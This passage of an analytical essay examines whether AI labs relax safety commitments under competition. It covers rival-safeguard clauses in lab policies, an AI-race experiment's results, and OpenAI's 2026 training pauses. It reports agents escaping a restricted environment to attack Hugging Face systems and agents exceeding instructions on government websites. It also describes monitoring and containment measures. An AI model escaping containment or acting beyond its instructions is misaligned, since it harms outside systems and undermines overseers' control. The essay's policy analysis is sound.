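| OpenAI | A rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Overall risk must not rise meaningfully, OpenAI must announce the change, and its safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's |
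| Anthropic | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards and poses a serious risk | Anthropic must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind | Other companies don't adopt similar protections | None in the passage quoted |

The reasoning is that a second dangerous product adds little risk once the first is on sale, which is sometimes true because an attacker who already has one unguarded model may gain little from another. But several companies can reason this way at once. Suppose one company's safeguards let through 50% of attacks and those of four others each let through 5%. All four could loosen theirs to let through 49% and still claim to be stricter than the worst. OpenAI's condition on overall risk should rule this out, but OpenAI decides whether it has met the condition.

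In March 2026, Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported that Anthropic had narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could pose a catastrophic risk. The company now promised to delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A rival could therefore end this commitment by catching up, even if its own safeguards were excellent. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that all the labs "succumb to the incentives", and blamed them for stalling regulation that might have stopped the race from escalating.

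These exceptions differ from risk compensation because Anthropic relaxed its promise during a period of intense competition, not because a safeguard had improved. A company may relax a promise at such a time even when its products are getting more dangerous. Anthropic still showed some restraint under the new wording, withholding Mythos Preview from general release the following month. Perhaps it also believed it had the lead its policy requires.

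### A race between paid volunteers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) tested how people behave under this kind of pressure. The experiment paired people recruited online as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and usually paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won a prize worth £2.

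A winner could still lose everything earned in the race to a setback:

chance of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds played Unsafe

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The main analysis covers 338 people and their choices from the second round on:

| Maximum risk | People | Average share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |
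| All groups | 338 | 58.4% |

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their taste for gambling would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was in how players responded to each other. In their fullest analyses, a player's odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high when a rival had just done so, at least for players who had just played Safe themselves and were in a typical position in the race.

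The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third in one of the two fullest analyses, but the effect was barely significant (p = 0.048). In the other analysis, it was smaller and not significant. But after choosing Unsafe themselves, players were estimated to be more likely to choose it again if they were ahead.

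The paper doesn't calculate the offset, but its results allow a rough estimate. Cutting the maximum risk from 60% to 10% is like giving a company a much better safeguard. If players had behaved the same, the chance of a setback for a winner with the average share of Unsafe choices would have fallen from 33.5% to 5.6%. It fell to 6.4% because people in the 10% group chose Unsafe more often, so their extra risk-taking cancelled only about 3% of the benefit. The researchers added that group later, and it had a different mix of nationalities, so some of the difference in behavior may not be due to the lower risk.

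The game's design also kept the offset small. Even if everyone in the 10% group had played Unsafe in every round, the offset would have been about 16%, because players could not go any faster. But AI companies can respond to a better safeguard by building a more powerful model. They can also harm outsiders, whereas a setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

### OpenAI's pauses

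The best evidence that companies also slow down comes from OpenAI. In July 2026, agents it was testing escaped their restricted environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

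OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If total computing power were fixed, OpenAI would be able to do about a sixth less of that work. Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

In response to the failure on September 20, OpenAI stopped the affected run, then halted all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Hours before announcing the pause, the company had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching government websites over the summer.

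The pause ended on October 1, but stricter containment remained. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, says that the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access and that the company can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI also monitors all internal uses that involve tools, because the July incident showed that isolated computers alone couldn't contain such capable models.

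OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI later proposed that all developers show they have adequate safeguards before passing agreed limits on capability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that OpenAI said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground. Shared limits would reduce that disadvantage and bind OpenAI's rivals too, so the proposal isn't purely a sacrifice.

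These pauses are consistent with risk compensation and hard to reconcile with the claim that AI companies already go as fast as they can and have no restraint to lose. If a company slows down when its safeguards fail, it may also speed up when they improve. OpenAI made additional safeguards a condition for resuming, much as Anthropic had for a general release. Training the same model offline, with closer monitoring and a quick way to stop it, is probably safer than what OpenAI was doing in September, but that advantage could disappear if OpenAI uses the new containment to train much more capable models.
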